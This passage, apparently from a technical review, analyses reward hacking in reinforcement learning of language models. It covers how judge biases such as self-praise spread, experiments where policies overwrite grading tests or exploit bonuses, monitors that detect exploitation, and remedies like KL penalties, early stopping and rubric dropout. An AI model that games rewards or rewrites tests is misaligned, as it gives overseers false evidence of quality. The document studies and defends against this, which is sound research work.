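For many projects, semi-online DPO is a sensible compromise. Lanchantin and colleagues got most of the benefit of online training on open-ended prompts with five or ten updates between refreshes. After each refresh, the developer can also count suspected features in the new batch before training on it. There is less evidence that cautious offline training followed by an online phase works as a safeguard. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that exploitation was higher after stronger offline regularization, though they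 tested only three settings and their measure of exploitation is inconsistent.

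## Tracking a bias as it grows during reinforcement learning

During an online run, a bias feature can stay rare for hundreds of steps and then spread to most of the policy's answers within a few dozen more. A simple model of this growth helps a developer decide what to measure and how often.

### From pressure to training steps

Suppose each training step adds a fixed amount of optimization pressure, called the step size. In the exponential model, each step multiplies the odds of a bias feature by exp(step size × bonus), provided the feature is otherwise unrelated to quality. With a step size of 0.1 and a bonus of 0.5, the multiplier is about 1.05. A feature that starts in 1% of answers has odds of 1 to 99, so it needs ln 99 / 0.05, or about 92 steps, to appear in half of all answers. A feature that starts in 0.01% of answers needs about 184 steps.

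| Step | Share of answers, base rate 1% | Share of answers, base rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 40 | 6.9% | 0.07% |
| 80 | 36% | 0.5% |
| 120 | 80% | 3.9% |
| 160 | 97% | 23% |
| 200 | 99.6% | 69% |
| 240 | 99.9% | 94% |

The odds grow by 5% at every step, but the share of answers with the feature grows unevenly. A step adds 0.05 percentage points when the share is 1% and 1.25 points when it is 50%. If the share starts at 0.01%, a chart of it would look flat for about 100 steps and then climb from 4% to 94% between steps 120 and 240. The odds may have been growing at the same rate since the first step, so a sudden rise in the share doesn't prove that the policy has just discovered an exploit.

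How fast a feature spreads depends on the total difference in score between answers with it and answers without it, so a correlation between the feature and quality changes the speed. If self-praising answers are also 0.2 points better than the others, the difference is 0.7, and self-praise goes from 1% to half of the answers in 66 steps instead of 92. If they are 0.2 points worse, the difference is 0.3, and it takes 153 steps.

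A KL penalty slows the growth and eventually stops it. With a penalty of 0.1 points per nat and a bonus of 0.5 points, self-praise that starts at 1% levels off at 60%, the same share it has at a pressure of 10.

### When the run seldom samples the feature

This calculation applies the bonus at every step, but a real run learns only from the answers it samples. Suppose a feature occurs in one answer in a million and the run samples 1,024 answers per step. According to the formula, half of the answers contain the feature by step 276. But if the base rate doesn't change, a 500-step run has a 60% chance of never sampling the feature, in which case the judge's bonus for it has no effect.

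Features that appear occasionally can also take longer than the formula predicts. In one experiment in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden bonus for using a particular word. The last column of the table shows the exponential model's predictions when we fit its growth rate to the two most common words.

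| Rewarded word | Base rate | Steps to reach half of the answers | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 | 28 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that no base rate above zero is low enough to be safe, and that rarity only delays exploitation. Five words are too few to establish that, and testing a rare word would have required a far longer run. The low base rates are also uncertain. All of them are multiples of 1/640, so "Tuesday" may have appeared in only one of 640 answers.

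Sampling explains why the rare words took so long. With 128 answers per step, a word with a base rate of 0.16% appears about once every five steps, and the steps in between do nothing to reinforce it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the exact size of a GRPO update when answers score either 0 or 1. The result also applies to equally good answers whose scores differ only by a bonus for some feature. If k of the G answers in a group have the feature, the update to its log odds is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G, which is zero when none or all of the answers have it. At a base rate of 0.01%, only 0.08% of groups of eight contain the feature, so its average growth rate starts near zero and increases as it spreads. The flat stretch is therefore longer than the exponential model predicts.

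Chance therefore strongly influences when exploitation starts. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 runs in which Qwen3 models solved programming problems with a loophole in the grading. In most runs, the policy could overwrite the tests that checked its program. The paper defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the loophole. Onset differed between repeated runs with identical settings, and a policy that exploited the loophole more often before training could reach onset later than one that exploited it less. Sampling more answers per prompt could bring onset forward, presumably because the exploit turned up sooner. Putting easy problems first also led to earlier onset than many other orders.

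Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that tracks the log odds of correct and exploiting answers for each prompt. It learns from past runs how reinforcing an exploit on one prompt changes the odds on the others. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the median onset of the exploit in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training set-ups. The average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for a prediction from five real runs of the larger model in the same set-up. A developer could use such a simulator to compare prompt orders before a long run, but only for a known exploit that can be detected in each answer.

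### What division by the group's spread does

As the first example of GRPO showed, dividing by the group's spread cancels the size of a bonus when the answers are otherwise equally good. If one of eight such answers gets a bonus of b, its score is 7b/8 above the group's mean and the standard deviation is √7 × b/8, so its advantage is √7, or about 2.65, whatever b is. (Some software computes the variance by dividing by seven instead of eight, which gives 2.47, the figure of about 2.5 in that example.)

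The next table shows roughly how much advantage the bonus alone gives one answer in a group of eight when the answers also differ in quality.

| Standard deviation of quality | Bonus of 0.5 | Bonus of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 0 | 2.65 | 2.65 |

The larger bonus has about ten times the effect of the smaller one when quality varies a lot, but nearly the same effect when quality hardly varies. A bias that is negligible early in training can therefore become strong later, once the policy's answers to a prompt are all about equally good.

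Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how destructive this can be. The policy was a language model that carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. It earned 10 points for completing a task and a small bonus for correctly predicting what it would observe next. A fixed rule scored the predictions, so no judge was involved. In groups where every attempt failed, the scores differed only through small terms such as the bonus, and GRPO magnified those differences. The policy's success rate often rose at first, but it fell to almost zero as the policy learned to stay in predictable situations, where its predictions became nearly perfect.

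Wang tried bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were about 7 to 9 in all three runs. They could exceed 2.65 because the algorithm normalized up to 200 steps together. Each run ended with a success rate of 1% or less. When Wang removed only the division by the spread, the policy did as well as one trained without the bonus.

Dr. GRPO, the best-known variant that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, only subtracts the group's mean. If the judge gives a bonus to one of eight otherwise equal answers, that answer's advantage is 0.44 for a bonus of 0.5 and 0.044 for a bonus of 0.05. For a feature found in 1% of otherwise equal answers, the formulas of Bay and Yearick imply that dividing by the standard deviation makes the average update about 6 times larger with the 0.5 bonus and about 60 times larger with the 0.05 bonus.

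Some evidence from judges supports dropping the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained policies against a learned reward model, with and without the division. Dropping it improved win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard and made the answers more varied. The paper attributes these gains to removing the noise that the division magnifies when the scores in a group are close together. Dropping the division had little effect where rewards were sparse and free of noise.

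Dropping the division also has drawbacks. It gives very hard prompts less weight, and in a small simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO made progress on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled. It also makes updates smaller overall. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when one answer in eight differs from the rest, the advantage shrinks nearly threefold. A comparison at the same learning rate could therefore make Dr. GRPO look safer only because it learns more slowly.

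A third variant, DAPO, keeps the division but discards groups in which all the scores are equal. This won't remove a judge's bias, because a bonus to a single response makes the scores unequal and the group is kept. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) examines a related risk, that a filter may keep groups it was meant to discard if it uses a score that includes extra reward terms.

### Onset in eight planted-bias runs

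Wang, Hao and colleagues planted biases in a judge and tracked their growth, which none of the papers above does. They used CHERRL, the environment behind the self-praise experiment described at the start. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench, with one of four planted biases in each run. Two copies of Qwen3.5-27B supplied the reward. One graded each answer against a rubric, and the other added a 0.5-point bonus if the answer had the feature that the bias favored. The researchers recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they could measure how much of the reward came from the bias.

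They considered exploitation to have begun when two conditions held at once. The average bonus had to pass a threshold between 0.08 and 0.12 points, and 15 to 30% of the highest-scoring answers had to contain the feature. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result as the onset. By then, roughly 16 to 24% of all answers were already receiving the bonus.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (range across thresholds) | Odds ratio |
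|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| Instruction following | Fixed format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature occurred in good answers (those with a clean score above 0.5) and in poor answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in poor answers. The two settings without exploitation were blessing phrases in instruction following and the fixed format on HealthBench.

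After onset, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in five of the six exploited runs. In the HealthBench run that rewarded particular words, it rose from 20% at step 93 to 60% at step 111. The exception was the fixed format, which took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%.

The researchers repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. The size of the bonus made almost no difference to the fixed format. In order of increasing bonus, it reached 20% at steps 171, 171 and 169, and 30% at steps 311, 311 and 312. The bonus made more difference to the rewarded words, which reached 20% at steps 139, 93 and 80, and took another 29, 18 and 20 steps to reach 60%.

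Defining onset as the point where the average bonus reaches 0.10 points exaggerates the effect of a larger bonus. The feature must appear in 33% of answers to reach that threshold when the bonus is 0.3, but in only 10% when it is 1.0. A larger bonus therefore leads to an earlier onset even if the feature spreads no faster.

Self-praise had the latest onset on both datasets but caused the largest loss in score, so an early onset didn't mean greater harm. Compared with clean training, the exploited runs lost 3.0 to 11.3 points on HealthBench and 6.0 to 9.6 points on IFBench.

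### What explains the different onsets

Wang, Hao and colleagues propose that a policy discovers a feature sooner if the feature tends to occur in good answers, because training reinforces it along with whatever makes those answers good. They also propose that a feature spreads more slowly after onset if it is hard for the policy to produce.

The odds ratios give the first explanation only moderate support. Across the six runs, their rank correlation with onset is −0.83. With so few runs, a correlation this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The correlation also comes mostly from the two self-praise runs, and without them it is −0.4.

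The runs with different bonuses fit the explanation poorly. With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the fixed format had a higher odds ratio than the rewarded words on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87), so its onset should have been earlier. Instead, it was 183 and 192 steps later. The researchers nevertheless report that the relation held for every bonus.

The correlation with quality also seems too weak to cause such long delays. If half of the answers without self-praise are good, an odds ratio of 0.57 means that 36% of the answers with self-praise are good. Even if a good answer scored a full point more than a poor one, the net advantage of self-praise would fall only from 0.5 points to 0.36, and in the exponential model its growth would take less than 40% longer. On HealthBench, self-praise took five times as long as the rewarded words to reach onset.

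The experiments with hidden words suggest that differences in base rate could produce much longer delays. But Wang, Hao and colleagues don't list base rates alongside the onsets, so nobody can separate the effect of rarity from the effect of the correlation with quality.

To test the second explanation, they asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature on request. It succeeded every time with the particular words, 98.7% of the time with blessing phrases, 95% with self-praise and 66% with the fixed format. The hardest feature was the one that spread slowly, but that is a single case. The difference in difficulty also seems too small to explain the difference in growth. If two attempts out of three succeed, an attempt earns about 0.33 points on average instead of 0.5, so growth should take about 1.5 times as long. But with the 0.5 bonus, after usage reached 20%, the log odds of the rewarded words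 grew about 26 times as fast as those of the fixed format. The rewarded format may also have clashed with formats that the instructions required.

Group normalization is another possible explanation, though this is an inference from GRPO's formula that the researchers didn't test. If the bonus already accounts for most of the spread in a group's rewards, increasing it changes the advantages very little. This fits the results for the rewarded words, where raising the bonus from 0.3 to 0.5 cut the time to reach 20% by a third, close to what the exponential model predicts. Doubling the bonus to 1.0 should then have halved the time, but cut it by only 14%. The fixed-format results are harder to explain this way, because the bonus would have had to account for most of the spread even at 0.3. Repeating the runs with Dr. GRPO would test the explanation directly, since it doesn't divide by the group's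 standard deviation and a larger bonus should therefore always speed up growth.

These onsets all come from one small model, and other model families may behave differently. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models were very slow to learn to exploit programming tasks in reinforcement learning unless they were prompted to look for exploits. After supervised training on exploits, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models generalized to exploiting other programming problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. The step numbers from CHERRL therefore don't show how long another policy can safely train.

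### What to log

A developer who suspects particular biases can follow them with a few measurements:

- how often each suspected feature occurs, both in all answers and in the highest-scoring ones
- the average difference in the training judge's score between answers to the same prompt with and without the feature
- the spread of scores in each group before the algorithm divides by it, and how much of that spread comes from the suspected feature
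- a reference judge's scores for a sample of new answers
- general properties such as length, formatting, vocabulary and KL divergence

The frequency is most informative on a log-odds scale, where growth at a constant rate is a straight line. Suppose self-praise rises from 1% to 2.7% of answers in 20 steps. The odds are growing by 5% per step, and at that rate half of the answers will contain self-praise after another 72 steps, even though the rise so far looks trivial on an ordinary chart. In a batch of 1,024 answers, a feature with a frequency of 1% appears about 10 times, give or take 3. That is too few to estimate a trend reliably, so the developer should combine several steps first.

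A bias usually shows up earlier in the highest-scoring answers than in a random sample, because the judge's bonus moves biased answers into the top group. Suppose 5% of answers contain self-praise, and the judge adds 0.5 points for it. If 10% of answers deserve a score of at least 0.99 and 60% deserve at least 0.49, with or without self-praise, then 24% of the answers that score 0.99 or more will contain self-praise. Twenty of those answers will include about five examples, compared with about one in a random sample of the same size.

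The spread within groups shows when small biases are likely to gain influence. In the ALFWorld runs, the bonus had the most influence in groups where every attempt failed. A developer who adds a known bonus can log its share of the spread directly, although Wang recorded only batch averages. A warning rule based on the same idea still predicted three collapses 13 to 73 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs.

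A stalled task score is another reason to check for exploitation. Prime Intellect rewarded a policy for writing short essays that met up to nine explicit requirements, and added a hidden bonus for the word "silver". The word reached half of the answers in 38 steps when the policy had to meet all nine requirements to earn any task reward, which it hardly ever did. It took 77 steps when the task reward was the share of seven requirements met, which let the policy keep improving. Adding a ban on the letter v, which rules out "silver", also encouraged exploitation because it made the task score harder to raise.

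A reference judge gives more direct evidence, and the samples can be small. If the difference between the two judges' scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 points across answers, scoring about 250 answers at each of two checkpoints gives an 80% chance of detecting a 0.05-point change in the average difference. In rubric-based training, the developer can also log the self-internalization gap, a measure from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that needs no judge.

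These measurements have to be frequent. The rewarded words in CHERRL went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, so a developer who checked every 50 steps could have missed the entire rise. A simple program that counts features uses little enough compute to run at every step. A reference judge, which uses more, can grade answers at longer intervals and whenever a count starts to climb.

### Finding exploitation in the logs

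If the developer doesn't know which features to count, a language model can search the logs for suspicious changes. Wang, Hao and colleagues built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent to do this. It receives the prompts, rubrics, answers, step numbers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, proposes what the exploit might be, uses Python to count how often it occurs, and narrows down the step where it began.

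On the six exploited runs, the agent's best version missed the reference onset by an average of 20 steps. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs missed it by an average of 33 to 70 steps, depending on the underlying model.

The researchers also tested a monitor that read the policy's reasoning as well as its answers. It detected exploitation in three of the six runs, none of them on HealthBench, and its estimates of when exploitation began in those three were off by 72 steps on average. A version that was also given the scores detected exploitation in the same three runs, with an average error of 100 steps.

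This comparison doesn't show that reasoning is useless for monitoring. The monitor read only 48 answers per run, three from each of 16 steps, and judged each step separately. The agent could choose which steps to read, compare them and count patterns. It processed about 17 times as much text, at a cost of about 5 cents per run. Because a phrase such as "feel free to ask" looks harmless in any single answer, comparing answers over time may have mattered more than seeing the reasoning. A fairer test would give a monitor both the reasoning and the agent's tools.

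The agent's results are limited evidence for live monitoring. The agent searched completed runs, so it could start from a late checkpoint where the exploit was obvious and work backwards, which isn't possible while a run is still in progress. The comparison also included only runs with exploitation, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a healthy run.

### When the bias is unknown

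Even a detector that finds the right step may misidentify the exploit. One version of the agent placed the start of self-praise on HealthBench within one step of the reference onset, but described the exploit as a format template. A developer who acted on that description would have penalised the wrong feature.

Broad changes in the answers can point to an exploit that nobody has identified yet. When Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday" in forest stories, the frequency of nine other tracked words shifted by more than 5 percentage points, and "iron" rose by 20 points. The policy was writing a different kind of story to fit the word in. But rewarding "copper", which suits a forest story, barely changed the frequency of other words. Monitoring vocabulary for broad shifts will therefore miss exploits that fit easily into normal answers.

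Such monitoring also raises false alarms. If a developer tracks 1,000 words and flags every change with a 1% probability of arising by chance, about ten words will be flagged even if the policy hasn't changed. Real improvement also changes the answers. A policy that learns to give better medical advice will probably mention doctors and symptoms more often, and the training judge will rightly score those answers higher.

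To tell exploitation from improvement, the developer can repeat the editing test from before training, now with answers from the current policy. If a feature has become more common, the developer removes it from some answers and has both judges grade the original and edited versions. If only the training judge's score falls, the feature is probably an exploit. If both scores fall, the feature may be useful or the judges may share a bias, so a person has to read the answers. In specialised subjects, that person needs to be an expert.

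Penalising a known exploit may be less effective than expected, because GRPO's division limits penalties as well as bonuses. Suppose a stronger judge checks a random few of the policy's answers and takes 100 points off any that use the exploit. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves that in a group of eight, one penalised answer can't get an advantage below −2.47, however large the penalty. The other seven get about +0.35 each, including any exploits that the judge didn't check. In the paper's example of a group with four exploits and four failed answers, spot checks left almost no net pressure against the exploit, while checking every answer produced strong pressure. The paper shows that spot checks give the right pressure on average if the judge checks whole groups and the algorithm scales up the correction after the division.

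## Deciding how far to train against a fixed judge

The training judge's score usually keeps rising whether or not the answers are still improving, so a developer needs another way to decide when to stop.

Quality often rises at first because a policy's early answers vary a lot in quality. Some contain errors or ignore half the question, and training makes these rarer because the judge gives them low scores. Once the common faults are gone, more of the remaining variation in score comes from whatever the judge over-rewards, and the policy begins to write answers unlike those anyone has checked the judge on. Quality can then start to fall, as the covariance identity shows.

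### The 2022 experiment

Human labels would have been too expensive for tracing this rise and fall, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. For each pair of answers, it marked the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels and used each one as a training judge. They optimized the policy, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty. The large model then scored the results, and the gap between its scores and the training judge's showed how far the policy had exploited the training judge.

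One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers, according to a small judge, was a sponge. The best of 100 was a tornado. The small judge's score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90, while the large model's had fallen from 0.48 to −0.34. (The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the large model liked even more than the sponge, so single questions are a poor guide.)

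Averaged over many prompts, the large model's score followed a regular curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in the reference score was approximately

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes how fast quality rises at first, and b describes how quickly the judge's errors cancel the improvement. Both come from fitting the measured curves, and they differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold at the very start of a run.

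The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1).

Suppose a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n. Quality peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing among about 147 answers. The gain at that peak is 0.8 standard deviations of the reference score, and it falls to 0.53 with 60,000 answers. For reinforcement learning, suppose a = 0.5 and b = 0.2. Quality then peaks at d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which is 20 nats, with a gain of 0.90.

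In the PPO runs, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The formula then gives the share of the peak gain that remains after a run of any length, whatever a and b are.

| Training length relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 0.75 | 97% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 89% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 0% |

Stopping at half the best training length loses 15% of the gain, while training for twice the best length loses 39%. A developer who can only guess the best length should therefore guess low.

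Where the peak falls depends heavily on the judge. In the reinforcement learning runs, a was about the same for reward models of all sizes, but b shrank as the reward model grew. In the example above, reducing b from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the gain from 0.90 to 1.55. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one but peaked at almost the same divergence. PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in scores, so a safe limit for one method doesn't carry over to the other.

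Developers can't calculate the peak before training, because a and b come from reference scores. They can fit the formula to the first part of a run and extrapolate, but this assumes the judge's errors grow smoothly. In the planted-bias runs of Wang, Hao and colleagues, self-praise began to rise sharply only after more than 450 steps, so a curve fitted to the first 300 would not have predicted the rise.

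### How far the labels reach

More training data also helps a reward model withstand optimization. Gao and colleagues' reward models hardly beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and training on the same comparisons four times didn't help. Above that threshold, more comparisons gave better results, but the researchers found no simple formula for the improvement.

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed that if a reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move at most K nats from its starting point, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

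The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and it derives two upper bounds on the gain. The first is the σ√(2K) limit described earlier. The second comes from the limited number of labels. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best suitable answer among those 2M. The best of m normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log m) above the average.

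The proof shows that a policy can come close to these ceilings by comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers once to get a complete ranking. Picking from this ranking gives a gain within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling, because the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M.

The law implies that returns from additional comparisons diminish quickly. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises log M from 9.2 to 11.5. If we ignore the constants, the achievable gain rises by 12% and the useful divergence by 2.3 nats. Diverging further brings no benefit. It also does no harm in the proof's setting, because the judge there is the best possible estimate from the available labels. Real reward models aren't the best possible estimates, so the law gives a ceiling on the gain but doesn't predict where quality begins to fall.

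Aouad and colleagues trained judges of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which also served as the reference judge. Each judge then chose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average quality its choices reached across the different numbers of answers.

For the smallest judge, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, log M explained 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M itself 57.1%. The data clearly rule out growth as fast as √M or M, but for that judge they can't distinguish √(log M) from log M. For the two larger judges, √(log M) fitted significantly better, though by small margins. Reweighting the answers exponentially instead of using best-of-n gave the same pattern. The researchers trained no policies, so the law is untested in reinforcement learning.

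In this experiment, the model that supplied the labels also defined quality, so the judges' errors came from having too few labels or too little capacity. The trend survived when random noise flipped about a third of the labels, but a labeller's bias doesn't average out as noise does. If the labeller adds half a point for self-praise, a reward model trained on 600 comparisons may barely pick this up, while one trained on 300,000 will learn the bonus accurately. More labels would then make the judge reproduce the labeller's bias more faithfully. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't capture errors in the labels themselves. The law also can't be applied to a prompted judge, which learns from no comparisons and so has no value for M.

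### What a KL penalty adds

A KL penalty is the traditional safeguard against over-optimization, but the evidence for it is mixed.

When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the reference score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the run level off at a smaller divergence, much like stopping earlier. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the training judge's score but did not improve the reference score. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

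If a penalty only acts like early stopping, it takes less compute to find the best divergence by stopping early. A single run without a penalty passes through every divergence up to its final one, and a reference judge can grade checkpoints along the way, whereas trying five penalty strengths takes five runs.

A KL penalty also failed to prevent the decline in Liu and colleagues' runs with direct-scoring judges. *ARMOR* (2026) tested penalties in runs that continued from the phase where over-optimization emerges, measuring divergence from the best policy known so far. It attributes the failure at ordinary strengths to averaging the penalty over the policy's own answers. A policy that abandons nine out of ten equally common kinds of answer diverges by only ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, so it can collapse onto a few rewarded patterns with little penalty. At an extreme strength, the penalty discouraged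 all changes, including useful ones.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics, using either a rule that checked the answer and its format or a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that saw the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on test questions.

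| Reward | Policy size | Untrained | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The penalty protected the larger policy when the judge was exploitable, but held the smaller one back when the reward was reliable. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because they compared policies at equal divergence, whereas these figures come from the end of training. Early stopping might also have prevented much of the loss in accuracy, since accuracy peaked early when the smaller policy trained against the judge without a penalty. Each result for the larger policy comes from a single run.

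Gradient regularization, the method in the last column, penalises steep gradients instead of distance from the starting model. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a slight change to the policy loses much of the reward, and they saw the gradient grow as exploitation began. The method needs little extra computation. In one of their set-ups, it added 0.09 seconds to each update, compared with 7.4 seconds for writing the answers. But they concede that it may favour an exploit on a flat peak. A judge might create such a peak by giving the same bonus to any wording of self-praise.

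*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a last-resort hedge, because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without fixing the reward. If the judge's errors have heavy tails, KL control can fail to limit the damage. A KL penalty is most useful in a run that nobody can watch closely, and a weak penalty makes sense when the reward is already reliable.

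### Two judges on one run

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) monitored training with two judges. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini to grade its answers against medical or science rubrics that averaged nearly 30 criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, and 368 from ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions.

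In both the medical and science runs, the training judge's score did not show when to stop. In the medical run, the training and reference scores both rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the judges widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the reference score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and had fallen about 22 points by step 600.

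The size of the gap alone proves little, because the reference judge may be stricter. A judge that is always 10 points too strict would lower its whole curve by 10 points but couldn't make it turn downwards. A downturn could still come from a judge whose errors change as the policy changes, so Yang and colleagues also looked at the answers. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. Every late science answer also hit the length limit, so truncation may explain part of the steep fall.

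A developer with such a curve needs a rule for when to stop. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes ending a run after two consecutive declines in an independent evaluation score and keeping the best checkpoint, and tests this rule on simulated training curves. Of the simulated reinforcement learning runs, 60% peaked and then declined, and the other 40% improved to the end. The rule caught 99.3% of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the improving ones. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 24.7% of the improving ones, because the loss levelled off at about the same point in both.

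False alarms were rare in the simulation because the healthy runs kept improving. The rule would produce more of them on a real plateau. If quality is constant and the measurement errors are independent, three successive scores fall in descending order one time in six, and the chance of this happening at least once over ten evaluations is 77%.

A safer rule requires the score to fall by more than the measurement error. Suppose the change in score between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 25 points across prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the average change has a standard error of 0.8 points, so a 3-point fall is easy to distinguish from noise. With 250 prompts, the standard error is 1.6 points and the same fall is borderline. A fall as steep as the one in science would be detectable with a few dozen prompts.

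### Changing the reward during training

Stopping accepts the judge as it is. Another option is to change the reward before the policy has fully exploited it.

The thorough approach is to retrain the judge on fresh labels for the policy's latest answers. Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds of retraining would add b × d × log k to the gain at distance d, if a and b stay the same in every round and the distances from each round sum to d. With b = 0.2 and d = 4.5, four rounds would add about 1.2 to the earlier gain of 0.90. They didn't test this, and the benefit can come late, as it did with Hahm and colleagues' planted keyword.

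Yang and colleagues instead vary which parts of a fixed rubric count toward the reward. At every step, Rubric Dropout removes a random share of each prompt's criteria from the reward but always keeps at least three. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still checks the full rubric in one request, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

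Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition and not an established mechanism, that dropout helps because a template that satisfies one criterion no longer earns a reward at every step. But the template's average reward hardly changes. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and a template gets undeserved credit for one of them, worth 0.1. If half of the criteria drop out, that one counts in half of the steps but is then worth 0.2, so the average is still 0.1. Dropout instead adds noise, mostly to answers whose advantage rests on a single criterion.

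The table gives the average reference scores over steps 400 to 600, well after the peak.

| Policy and subject | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the late score in 11 of the 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. On the 8B medical policy, the only one tested at this rate, dropping about 60% of the criteria lowered the score by half a point, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a group's answers did worse still, with a late score of 27.0 compared with 28.2 for the unchanged rubric.

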